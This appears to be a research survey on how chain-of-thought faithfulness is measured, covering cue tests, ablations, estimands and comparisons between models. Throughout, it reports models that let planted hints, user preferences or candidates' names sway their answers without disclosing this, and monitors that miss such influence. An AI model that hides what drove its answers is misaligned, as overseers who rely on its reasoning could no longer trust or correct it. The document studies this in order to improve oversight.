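Truncation can miss text that matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked at steps where the probability of the final answer jumped, and found that cutting the chain just before such a step had little effect on average. The model could apparently work out the same answer again from the remaining text. A null result therefore shows that the model could replace the missing step, but the step may still have contributed to the answer in the original run.

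Filler tests tend to err in the other direction. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model decides whether to intervene or abstain. Without any reasoning, it intervened almost every time, and disrupting the reasoning format was enough to push it towards intervening. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved its decisions back towards the original ones, so the content mattered, but less than a simple ablation suggested. The length of the filler also matters, because extra tokens give a model extra computation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) gives most weight to interventions that keep the amount of computation equal. A long row of dots comes closer to doing this than the single ellipsis that Zaman and Srivastava used.

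Removing the reasoning is also different from replacing it with uncued reasoning. Suppose that in the running example the model gives the hinted answer 55% of the time when dots replace its reasoning and the cue stays in the prompt. The filler test would then find an effect of 5 points (0.60 − 0.55), while the indirect effect with the cue in the prompt is 25 points. The indirect effect is larger because uncued reasoning usually supports "Mississippian", while dots don't support any answer.

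Zaman and Srivastava ran the filler test on flips that their judge had marked as unacknowledged, with the cue still in the prompt. A selection of the results shows how widely they vary:

| Model and dataset | Cue | Unacknowledged flips tested | Answer changed with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it, ARC-Easy | Professor | 1,181 | 531 (45%) |
| gemma-3-4b-it, StrategyQA | Professor | 83 | 0 (0%) |
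| Qwen-3-32B, OpenbookQA | Professor | 55 | 31 (56%) |
| Qwen-3-32B, OpenbookQA | Black squares | 65 | 47 (72%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, OpenbookQA | Metadata tag | 471 | 1 (0.2%) |

The mediation analysis found an indirect effect through gemma's reasoning on StrategyQA, although the second row seems to show that the reasoning had no influence. Both can be true if the interaction is negative. With the professor's opinion in the prompt, the model can reach the hinted answer without the text, but the text can still change its answer when the opinion is absent.

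Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, ran an edit test and a direct-effect test on the same questions, using GPT-3.5 on six kinds of task. For the edit test, they left the prompt alone and corrupted the model's reasoning, replacing numbers with random digits in the maths tasks and negating the last third of the statements in the logic tasks. For the direct-effect test, they kept the reasoning and added to the prompt a sentence endorsing a wrong answer.

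| Task | Accuracy, original | Reasoning corrupted | Misleading cue added, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.2% | 76.4% | 22.8% |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 0% | 41.2% |
| GSM8K | 74.2% | 1.8% | 74.6% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.0% | 42.7% | 50.3% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.8% | 49.5% | 56.3% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 48.0% | 44.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-3.5's answers followed the cue rather than the written reasoning on addition, and the reverse on GSM8K. The last column shows the cue's natural direct effect on accuracy, based on one chain per question, because the model wrote the retained chains without the cue. Bao and colleagues also repeated the test with perfect reasoning supplied, which measures a controlled direct effect. The cue then lowered accuracy on multiplication by 15 points instead of 4, which illustrates how much a controlled effect can depend on the text supplied.

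In a related design, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) leaves the question unchanged and inserts a hint at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. If the hint leads the model to omit something that its normal answer includes, the inserted text has affected the output. This design isolates the effect of the reasoning text on the answer, but it can't show whether a cue in the prompt would have led the model to write such text.

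### Evidence that models bypass their reasoning

Two papers from 2026 draw more pessimistic conclusions. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) argues that answers often don't depend on the reasoning at all. The researchers replaced a model's internal states at the chain-of-thought positions with states from a run without reasoning, and measured how far the probability of a reference answer fell. Their score compares this fall with the fall after replacing states at random positions elsewhere, and a score of zero means the chain mattered no more than other parts of the prompt. The score averaged 0.166 and was zero for four of the eight prompts.

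Eight prompts on a model with half a billion parameters can't support a general claim. Before any intervention, the model gave the reference answers a probability of at most about five in a million, so the scores describe answers it would almost never have produced. The method replaces states rather than words, and the study includes no cue. Its results therefore don't contradict Zaman and Srivastava's, which concern a different effect in larger models.

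*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers had twelve models fill in an intermediate structure, such as a grading rubric or a record of each step in a program, and then give a decision that a fixed rule determines from that structure. They edited the structure, left the input alone, and checked whether the decision followed. When the decision had to match the structure both before and after the edit, the average score fell by about 18 to 24 percentage points on three tasks and by 7 on the fourth.

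Part of this drop would occur even if models relied only on the structure. A model that applies the rule correctly 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, would be consistent once in 80% of cases and twice in 64%, a gap of 16 points. Somov and colleagues found that most of the fragility disappeared when an external tool computed the decision, so difficulty in applying the rule probably explains much of it.

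It can't explain the largest gaps. On the programming task, Qwen3-235B's output matched its own record 74% of the time before the edit and the altered record only 17% of the time afterwards. The model could compute the output directly from the program, and it seems to have done so. It doesn't seem to have been correcting an obvious error, the way GPT-4 did in Paul and colleagues' study, because across the tasks models generally followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that removed them, the reverse of what error correction would produce. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the removed errors came from items that the model had found difficult.

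These experiments suggest that the written reasoning usually affects the answer. It controls the answer most reliably when the model has no easier way to reach it, such as a cue that states the answer outright.

### When silent reasoning carries the influence

*CASE* calls a model faithful if the prompt affects the answer only through the chain of thought. By that definition, a model is perfectly faithful if the cue's whole 30-point effect passes through chains that never mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava are more cautious and don't claim that every such chain is faithful.

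There is a case for counting these chains as faithful, since the written argument leads to the answer and a reader can examine it. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model reaches the hinted option by treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. A reader can spot that stretch, and correcting it would probably change the answer, whereas correcting the argument has no effect when a cue acts on the answer directly.

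A chain of thought can give the reasons for an answer without showing why the model raised those reasons. Macar and colleagues studied this in hiring decisions by Qwen3-8B. They gave it the same CV under names that suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a white candidate. The name affected which considerations came up in the reasoning, such as whether the candidate seemed overqualified, and those considerations affected the decision. Someone reading the reasoning to check for discrimination would still be misled, because the model might not have raised the same objection under another name.

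Silent mediation can also be harder to catch than a bypass, because the cue has shaped the reasoning and the text agrees with the answer. A bypass can leave a visible mismatch, such as reasoning that supports "Mississippian" followed by the answer "Hohokam". A cue test is meant to find out whether the model discloses an influence, so silent mediation should count as a failure to disclose. The indirect effect is still worth reporting beside the acknowledgment rate, because it indicates whether reading and correcting the reasoning could change the outcome.

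Models can rank differently on how often they acknowledge a hint and on how much their answers depend on the written reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The researchers then measured how far each model's answer probabilities shifted when it couldn't consult its reasoning while answering. The shift was smaller for Qwen3-8B.

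Jia and colleagues use acknowledgment as the standard for faithfulness, so they conclude that this measure is biased. A simpler explanation is that the measure and acknowledgment capture different things. The hint stays in the prompt when the reasoning is hidden, so a model that openly defers to the hint can defer to it again. Their preferred measures, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and the reasoning, ranked the models in the expected order. But with only two models, an unrelated measure would have had a 50% chance of doing the same.

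One study also tested whether an acknowledgment in the reasoning influences the answer. When a hinted number appears in both the prompt and the reasoning, the experimenter can alter either copy and see which change affects the answer more. The study used a small model trained on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right three quarters of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the copy in the prompt. Three of the four modified training methods kept the copy in the reasoning at least about as influential as the one in the prompt. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, an acknowledgment there may still be true, but a monitor couldn't change the answer by editing it.

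### The case for separate evidence

In November 2026, Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers should test each link between a model's computation, its reasoning, its answer and a monitor's verdict, because evidence for one link doesn't establish another.

The first study concerns security flaws in code. Altering an internal direction associated with identifying vulnerabilities changed the verdict of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. A panel of three language models then graded the model's analyses, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its grades matched the human ones only 42% of the time, and always choosing the most common grade would have matched 53%. The panel's failure therefore isn't evidence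 that the reasoning was unfaithful.

The second study uses professor cues on 398 questions. A monitor correctly separated 11 changed answers from 11 unchanged ones. But the monitor also had access to the correct answers, and a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning helped. Li and colleagues then tested whether chains were more likely to acknowledge the cue when restoring internal states from an uncued run moved the model back towards its original answer. Across 30 chains, the correlation was 0.006.

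That correlation is weak evidence that acknowledgment and causal influence are unrelated. With 30 chains, the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.37. Li and colleagues also selected cases where restoring the states worked well, which reduces variation and makes a correlation harder to detect. Among the nine chains with changed answers, the correlation was 0.58, but this estimate is also too uncertain to interpret. The researchers acknowledge these limits and treat the question as unresolved.

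Their general argument doesn't depend on the correlation, since the examples of silent mediation and of acknowledgments that don't affect the answer show that each property can occur without the other. They didn't test the link from reasoning to answer, so they list it as assumed and suggest testing it with controlled edits to the reasoning. The four-run design could also test it, but 73% of their chains mention the cue, which leaves about eight that an experimenter could transplant into a prompt that doesn't mention a professor.

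## Estimands that keep the population fixed

Flip rules, significance filters and correctness filters all select cases based on a model's own behaviour, so two models can get different scores because they were scored on different cases. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring every model on the same items with the same weights. There are several ways to do this, and they measure different things.

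### Unacknowledged influence over all items

Someone deploying a model may want to know how often a cue will change an answer without the chain of thought acknowledging it. For one item, this rate is

u = Pr(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0, A(1) = 0),

and the score is its average over every item in the test. Estimating it takes repeated runs of both arms and a judge to read the cued chains of thought.

Separate runs can't show which silent answers the cue caused, but they do limit the number. Let b be the probability that a cued run gives the hinted answer without acknowledging the cue, which is 0.36 in the running example. The cue can't have silently caused more than those 36 answers in every 100 runs. It also can't have caused more answers than there are runs that would have gone another way without it, which is 1 − p0, or 70 in 100. The lower limit is b − p0, the same difference that can prove silent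 influence exists, or 6 in 100. In general,

max(0, b − p0) ≤ u ≤ min(b, 1 − p0),

which gives a range of 6% to 36% for the running example. Like Fu and colleagues' bounds on causal recall, these hold however one links the two arms.

Unlike those bounds, these narrow if the cue never pushes the model away from the hinted answer. In the running example, the cue then causes exactly 30 answers, so at most 30 can be silent and the range becomes 6% to 30%.

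The range for u is never wider than p0, even for a weak cue. Suppose a cue raises the rate of hinted answers from 5% to 10% and the model acknowledges the cue in half of those answers. Causal recall could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but u is between 0% and 5%. The formula for u doesn't divide by the cue's effect, so weak items don't have to be filtered out. In the hint tests on DeepSeek's distilled models, 252 of 445 science questions were never eligible for the 7-billion-parameter version, but all 445 would count towards this rate.

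Averaging max(0, b − p0) over items gives a tighter lower limit for a whole test than subtracting the average p0 from the average b. Suppose that on one item the model silently gives the hinted answer in half of the cued runs and never gives it without the cue. On another item, it gives the hinted answer in half of the uncued runs and never gives it silently with the cue. The item limits are 50% and 0%, for an average of 25%. Subtracting the averages gives zero, because the second item's difference of −50% cancels the first item's 50%.

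However, the item-by-item version is biased upwards with few runs, because it turns negative errors into zeros and keeps positive ones. Take an item where the cue has no effect and both b and p0 are 0.3. With 30 runs per arm, the estimated difference has a standard error of 12 points, and the estimated max(0, b − p0) averages about 5%. If every item in a test were like this, we would wrongly estimate that the cue silently caused 5% of answers. The pooled difference doesn't have this bias, so it is safer unless each item has hundreds of runs.

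The main weakness of this rate is that it multiplies two separate quantities, the share of runs with a cue-driven answer and the share of those answers that don't acknowledge the cue. A model that the cue sways in 10% of runs, with no acknowledgment in any of them, has a rate of 10%. A model that the cue sways in 50% of runs, with acknowledgment in 80% of those, has the same rate.

This combination suits a hospital deciding whether a model can read referral letters that may contain planted remarks, because the hospital benefits equally whether the model learns to ignore the remarks or to report them. A developer who wants to know whether training made a model more candid needs a different combination, because this rate can fall without any change in how often the model reports being swayed.

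The rate also depends on the questions in the test. If a developer doubles a test by adding questions so easy that no cue has any effect, the rate halves for every model. The rate predicts what will happen in deployment only if the mix of questions and cues in the test is similar to the mix in deployment.

### Separate rates for following and disclosing a cue

Reporting susceptibility and disclosure separately as well as combined shows why a rate changed. Gema and colleagues did this in August 2026 for 15 open-weight models. Their cues reveal a user's preference, such as a political leaning, in either the user's message or a tool's output. Some cues summarise the preference, while others leave the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

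They report three rates. The cue-following rate is the share of cued answers that take the user's side. The verbalized commitment rate is the share of those answers whose chain of thought includes a stated intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. This is stricter than acknowledgment, which only requires mentioning the preference. Unverbalized adoption is the share of cued answers that take the user's side without such a statement, so it equals the first rate multiplied by one minus the second. If half the cued answers take the user's side and 60% of those include the statement, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

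The two OLMo models show why the separation matters. When the preference came from a tool, they rarely stated an intention to tailor the answer. For the larger model, this commitment rate was 77 points lower than when the preference was in the user's message, the largest gap of any model. But OLMo's answers also seldom followed preferences that came from a tool, so unverbalized adoption stayed low. GPT-OSS also had a low commitment rate but often followed the cue, which is worse for someone relying on the chain of thought.

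The separate rates also help explain changes within a model. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned for longer about preferences summarised in the user's message, its commitment rate rose from 15% at low reasoning effort to 60% at medium and 82% at high. It followed the cues about as often at every level, so unverbalized adoption fell because the model stated its intention more often. Gema and colleagues caution that longer chains also give the judge more text in which to find such a statement.

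In another experiment, they told models to attribute each piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap in unverbalized adoption between tool results and user messages on seven models, but on four of them mostly by raising unverbalized adoption for user messages. Reporting only the gap would have made this look like an improvement.

Gema and colleagues describe unverbalized adoption in their abstract as a share of all cued samples, but in their methods they count only eligible ones. A cued response is eligible if it takes a stance and the model's uncued response to the same scenario, with the same random seed, was uncommitted. They also exclude the fewer than 3% of responses in which the model seems to suspect a test.

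In one of their examples, a user asks for arguments to raise at a county meeting about resettling 200 Afghan refugees, and a tool returns old messages in which the user sympathises with refugees. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning calls for a balanced answer, but its answer argues only for accepting the refugees. Without the messages, the model refused to answer. The rule counts a refusal as uncommitted, so the cued response is eligible. When the messages suggested conservative views instead, the model argued against accepting the refugees, which is better evidence of the cue's influence than the refusal.

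The rule is meant to count fewer answers that the model would have given anyway but, like the flip rule, it mainly changes the weight of each scenario. Each scenario appears with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always picked a side would agree with them half the time. The pooled cue-following rates in the study were between 43% and 58%. Unverbalized adoption is therefore closer to b, the upper limit on silent influence, than to u.

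The rule does less harm to comparisons between tool results and user messages because both use the same uncued response. The two sets of cases can differ only because the cued answer must take a stance. Comparisons between models are weaker because each model has its own eligible set.

### Items where the cue moves both models

An evaluator can compare how candid two models are using just the items on which the cue sways both of them. A model that a cue never sways has no rate of admitting that it was swayed. Clinical trials have a similar problem, called truncation by death, when patients die before researchers can measure the outcome. A patient who died after six months has no quality of life at one year. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes such undefined outcomes from outcomes that exist but that nobody recorded.

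Comparing only the survivors can mislead. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients would survive with or without a treatment, and 80% of them would have a good quality of life either way. Another 20, who are frailer, would survive only with the treatment, and 20% of them would have a good quality of life. The other 20 would die regardless. Then 52 of the 80 treated survivors (65%) would have a good quality of life, compared with 48 of the 60 untreated survivors (80%). The treatment seems to lower the share of survivors with a good quality of life by 15 percentage points, although it harmed nobody and saved 20 lives.

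Researchers can instead target the survivor average causal effect, which is the average difference in outcomes among patients who would survive under either treatment. In this example it is zero. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) calls these patients always-survivors. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki explain in *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) that researchers can't pick out the always-survivors without strong assumptions, because each patient's survival is observable under only one treatment.

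For language models, the choice of model corresponds to the treatment, being moved by the cue corresponds to survival, and disclosure corresponds to quality of life. The evaluator has a large advantage over the medical researcher because both models can answer every item. Whether a cue moves a model on an item depends on p0 and p1, which the evaluator can estimate for both models with repeated runs.

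Suppose the cue moves models H and J on different parts of a 200-item test, and that neither gives the hinted answer without it.

| Items | Number | H's disclosure rate | J's disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue moves both | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| Cue moves only H | 60 | 20% | undefined |
| Cue moves only J | 10 | undefined | 80% |
| Cue moves neither | 90 | undefined | undefined |

Averaged over the items that move each model, H's rate is 32% and J's is 56%. On the 40 items that move both, they are equal. The estimand is

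the average of (rH − rJ) over items where the cue moves both H and J,

where r is a model's causal recall on an item. When p0 isn't zero, each r is a range, and so is the difference. If one model's average is between 28% and 48% and the other's is between 60% and 80%, the second is ahead by 12 to 52 points. The order is then certain apart from sampling error, even though the size of the gap isn't.

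Restricting the comparison to items eligible for both models leaves fewer items. In the tests on DeepSeek's distilled models, about 18 of 90 competition maths problems were eligible for the 7B version and about 17 for the 14B version. At most about 17 problems could be eligible for both, and only three or four would be if eligibility for one model were unrelated to eligibility for the other. Of the 445 science questions, at most about 71 could be eligible for both, and about 12 would be if eligibility were unrelated. The true overlap probably lies in between, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for a similar one.

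If the difference in disclosure between two models has a standard deviation of 40 points across items, the margin of error is about ±9 points with 71 shared items and about ±23 with 12. Comparing models on the same items improves precision a little, because item features that affect both models equally cancel out.

Noisy item selection makes the loss worse. An item with the running example's 30-point effect passes OpenAI's split-sample rule about 45% of the time. An item with that effect on both models would therefore pass for both only about 20% of the time. More runs per item would reduce this loss.

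The shared items may also be unusual. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) warns that always-survivors may not resemble the patients who entered a trial, and that the group can change as follow-up continues. Similarly, when a laboratory compares each new model with the previous one, the set of shared items changes with each comparison, so the differences don't add up to a trend. With three models, H can disclose more than J on the items they share, J more than K on theirs, and K more than H on theirs, which leaves no overall order. Using only items that move all three models prevents this but leaves even fewer items.

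### Reweighting to a fixed mix

An evaluator can keep more of the data by reweighting each model's results to the same mix of items. Public health statisticians do this when they compare death rates between a young country and an old one. They calculate the rate in each age group and average the rates using one standard population. For a cue test, with items in groups g, the score is

sum over groups of q(g) × r(g),

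where r(g) is the model's disclosure rate in the group and the weights q(g) add up to 1 and are the same for every model.

Models A and B from the earlier example had the same disclosure rates, 90% on easy items and 30% on hard ones, but their flip-based scores were 42% and 60%. If easy and hard items each get half the weight, both models score 60%.

The evaluator can get the same result by weighting each flip by the inverse of the flip rate for items of that difficulty. A flips on 10% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, so each easy flip has a weight of 10 and each hard flip a weight of 2.5. A's 10 easy flips then have a total weight of 100, as do its 40 hard flips. The acknowledged flips have a total weight of 90 among the easy items and 30 among the hard ones, so A's score is 120/200 = 60%.

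A fixed mix also prevents the reversal in which A disclosed more than B on both kinds of item but scored lower overall. If A's rates were 95% and 40%, its reweighted score would be 67.5%, compared with 60% for B. Any other fixed mix would also put A ahead. When A discloses more on one kind of item and B on the other, the ranking can depend on the mix, so the evaluator should publish the rates for each kind and explain the weights.

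Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every model must produce some cue-driven answers in every group that has weight. If B never followed a cue on hard items, its disclosure rate there would be undefined. Having very few cue-driven answers is almost as bad. If B had a 1% chance of following the cue on each of the 100 hard items, a single run of the test would contain no hard flips 37% of the time. When a run contained exactly one, that flip would determine half of B's score. The evaluator can collect more runs, merge groups, or drop the hard items for every model. Dropping them restricts the comparison to items where the cue changes both models' answers, which is the previous estimand.

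The weights correct only for differences that the groups capture. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* provides a rare check on this, because Pan and Pan knew the scores for both correct answers (58.1% for GLM-5.3) and all cases (50.7%). They reweighted the correct answers to match the full set of tasks on the number of operations an edit could target. This removed only 23% to 34% of the gap, leaving a score of about 56%. The reweighted score would have been 50.7% if the number of operations had captured every relevant difference.

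A cue test can do better by treating each item as its own group and averaging the items' disclosure rates with equal weight. This average doesn't assume that the flips from one item resemble those from another. But it requires enough cue-driven answers from every model on every item, which worsens the overlap problem.

### Scoring every part of the question

The measure in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) avoids the overlap problem by also counting the parts of a question that have little effect. It tests whether explanations cite the parts that influence the answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man for a nursing job 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal traits but never gender.

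Their method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as age and gender, and to rewrite the question with each one changed. A concept's effect is how far the distribution of answers moves, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ. They also record how often explanations credit each concept. A question's score is the correlation between these two quantities across its concepts, and a model's score is the average over all questions. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, this kind of correlation rose while the flip-based score fell.

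Every question counts equally for every model, whether or not any answer flips. When a model rarely cites an unimportant concept, that is evidence of faithfulness, whereas a flip-based score would exclude it. Each question has only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions to make the estimates more stable.

However, a correlation ignores how often a model cites concepts overall. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0, 1 and 2. A model that cites them 0%, 40% and 80% of the time has a correlation of 1, and so does a model that cites them 0%, 4% and 8% of the time, even though the second model almost never discloses what influenced it. Concepts with little effect can also make a model look more faithful than it is about the concepts that matter. On a test of social bias, the models were faithful about background context, which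 had little effect and which they seldom cited, but less so about people's identity and behaviour. A correlation is therefore useful for finding which influences a model fails to disclose, but it can't replace a disclosure rate.

### Testing the measures themselves

A well-defined estimand specifies which cases count, but the test applied to each case may still fail to distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning. Checking the test requires examples of reasoning that the researcher already knows to be faithful or unfaithful.

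*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) constructs such examples by altering what a model believes. Suppose one version of a model believes that Rihanna is a researcher and another believes that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A good measure should score the matching explanation higher. A measure's diagnosticity is the share of explanation pairs in which it does so, and random scoring would get 0.5.

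They used four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. In the main experiments, they altered beliefs by adding the new facts to the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. These are the results for five measures designed for chains of thought, with Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second:

| Measure | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
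|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Compare which input words matter (CC-SHAP) | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

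Most of the scores are close to chance. Replacing the reasoning with filler worked well for one model on fact checking but did much worse than chance for the other. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of eight results. No measure was significantly better than chance on multi-step questions. Tests on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size.

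Each pair has the same question, answer and model, so these failures can't come from selecting different cases. They show that a measure can fail even when the population is fixed.

Some of the results are less damning than they look. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It nearly always did for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, so the labels for analogies may be wrong. The model also did not write these explanations. In a separate check, its own chains of thought often omitted the altered belief.

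The measure closest to a cue test inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Its diagnosticity was 0.000 for both models on all four tasks. Ties count as failures, so this score doesn't mean that the measure rated the unfaithful explanation higher every time. A yes-or-no measure ties whenever it scores both explanations the same, which is likely here because neither explanation was written with the inserted word in mind. Ties probably also explain much of the improvement when the measures used changes in the model's probabilities instead. For the filler test on fact checking, diagnosticity rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

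Agreement with human labels is also low. Shen and colleagues compared several measures with their experts' judgments on a set of logic questions, using kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models, kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.30 for inserting mistakes and from −0.15 to 0.13 for cutting the reasoning short. The experts couldn't observe the models' computation either, so low agreement doesn't prove that the measures are wrong.

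Both studies mainly test edits to the reasoning. Gema and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for disclosure rates. They asked two monitors to detect answers tailored to the user's preference, with answers from the largest model in each of eight families and four ways of delivering the cue. Across the 32 combinations, the monitors did worse where unverbalized adoption was higher, with a correlation of −0.54 for one monitor and −0.78 for the weaker one. The rate therefore seems to measure something that matters for oversight. But the same judge supplied the rates and the labels for the monitors' test, and harder cues could have affected both.

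No choice of population can remove the judge's errors. When a second judge scored Gema and colleagues' transcripts, it gave every model a higher commitment rate. The two judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.85 for commitment and 0.74 for unverbalized adoption. If a judge missed a fifth of the 24 acknowledgments in the running example, b would rise from 36% to about 41%, and the lower limit on silent influence would rise from 6% to 11%. If the judge missed more acknowledgments from one model than from another, the comparison would be biased even on identical items.

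A more direct check would be to train a model to acknowledge cues at a known rate, test it on items where p0 is zero, and see whether the score matches that rate. Until a measure passes this check, an evaluator should publish the judge's instructions and error rates with the score.

The best estimand depends on what the evaluator needs to decide:

| Purpose | Estimand | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
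| Decide whether to deploy a model that will read untrusted text | Rate of unacknowledged influence over all items, as a range | Both arms of every item, in the mix expected in use |
| Learn how candid one model is when a cue changes its answer | Causal recall, as a range | Items with p0 close to zero |
| Compare how candid two models are | Difference in causal recall on items where the cue moves both | Both models on every item, with separate runs for choosing and scoring items |
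| Compare many models, or track versions over time | Disclosure rate reweighted to one fixed mix | Cue-driven answers from every model in every group |
| Find out why a model's silent influence rose or fell | Cue-following and disclosure rates, reported separately | The same items before and after the change |
| Find which kinds of influence a model hides | Effect and citation rate of each part of the question | Rewritten versions of every question |
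| Learn whether correcting the reasoning would change the answer | Indirect effect | Chains of thought transplanted between prompts |

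## Which published comparisons between models survive

Most readers see faithfulness scores in comparisons, such as claims that reasoning models are more open than ordinary ones, that one developer's model beats another's, or that a new training method helps. To support a conclusion about the models, a comparison should pass four checks. The models should answer the same questions with the same cues. The cue should change answers more often than they would change by chance. The models should be scored on the same cases, or on sets that overlap so much that the cases that differ can't explain the difference in scores. That difference should be larger than the uncertainty about which answers the cue caused and how often the judge was wrong.

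A claim survives if it passes all four tests. Some claims go beyond their evidence but hold for a narrower estimand. A claim is undetermined if the published numbers are consistent with it being true or false, and it fails if the numbers contradict it or measure something else.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of its flips and DeepSeek-V3 in 7%. Both models saw the same questions and the same cue, and the same judge read their reasoning. But each score covers only that model's own flips, so the gap could come partly from the models flipping on different questions.

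There is a limit to how large a gap this can produce. Suppose that R1 and V3 are equally candid on any given question, and that a share s of each model's flips falls on questions that flipped both. Those questions add the same amount to both scores. If the acknowledgment rate averages y on the questions that flipped only R1 and z on those that flipped only V3, the scores differ by

(1 − s) × (y − z).

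Since y − z can't exceed 100 points, composition can't produce a gap larger than the share of flips that the models don't have in common. If the models have different numbers of flips, the smaller common share determines the limit. With half of the flips in common, the limit is 50 points, which is less than the observed gap.

With less overlap, composition could explain the gap only if the two sets of questions were very different. If the models shared a quarter of their flips, the questions that flipped only R1 would need an acknowledgment rate 69 points higher than those that flipped only V3. With no overlap, the difference would still have to be 52 points. Differences that large are implausible for questions from one test paired with one cue, especially since the two models share a base and probably struggle with many of the same questions. The invented example with easy and hard items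 was built to show a large effect, and it reached 18 points.

Chance flips could also lower V3's score, because they come without an acknowledgment. But V3's corrected rate would reach 59% only if chance explained 88% of its flips. At this experiment's noise level, that would require V3 to flip on fewer than 2% of questions.

The choice of judge is a more serious problem. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran several classifiers on the same flips. On professor cues, the acknowledgment rate was 97.3% with a classifier that mostly counts mentions of the professor, and 53.9% with a stricter one that checks whether the reasoning relies on the professor. Chua and Evans also required more than a mention. V3's reasoning may therefore mention the professor much more than 7% of the time without acknowledging any influence. If so, the gap in mentions would be smaller.

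The result may not extend to other cues either. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The claim therefore holds for a narrower estimand, the rate at which a model acknowledges a professor's opinion when that opinion changes its answer. This rate is far higher for R1 than for V3.

Later work on reasoning without planted cues supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. The Putnam study found a gap of about 17 points between R1 and V3 in unacknowledged shortcuts, but it counted only correct solutions. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* shows in simulations that this filter can reverse a ranking. At least 53% of R1's correct solutions are to problems that V3 didn't solve, so differences in which problems each model solved could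 in principle produce a gap three times the one observed. Without scores on the problems both models solved, we can't determine whether the claim holds.

### The March 2026 ranking of open-weight models

Young's ranking of twelve open-weight models, with a spread of about 50 points, passes the first check. Every model answered the same questions with the same cues, once per arm at temperature zero.

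Two classifiers judged the flips. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an overall rate of 69.7%, and the other classifier produced 82.6%. The second is a pipeline that searches each chain of thought for telltale phrases and passes chains without a match to a panel of three other language models. Young warns that the absolute rates depend on the classifier but adds that "relative rankings remain stable across both classifiers".

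The table shows the published rates and two other measures calculated from the same data. The fifth column weights the five cue types equally. The last column shows the number of silent flips (flips without an acknowledgment) per 100 runs with a text cue. The denominator is the same for every model, at 2,490 runs.

| Model | Flips | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, pipeline | Sonnet, cue types weighted equally | Silent flips per 100 cued runs, Sonnet / pipeline |
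|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 97.6% | 74.6% | 3.6 / 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 84.9% | 94.7% | 65.1% | 4.7 / 1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 81.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 7.6 / 11.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 75.3% | 96.0% | 61.0% | 7.4 / 1.2 |
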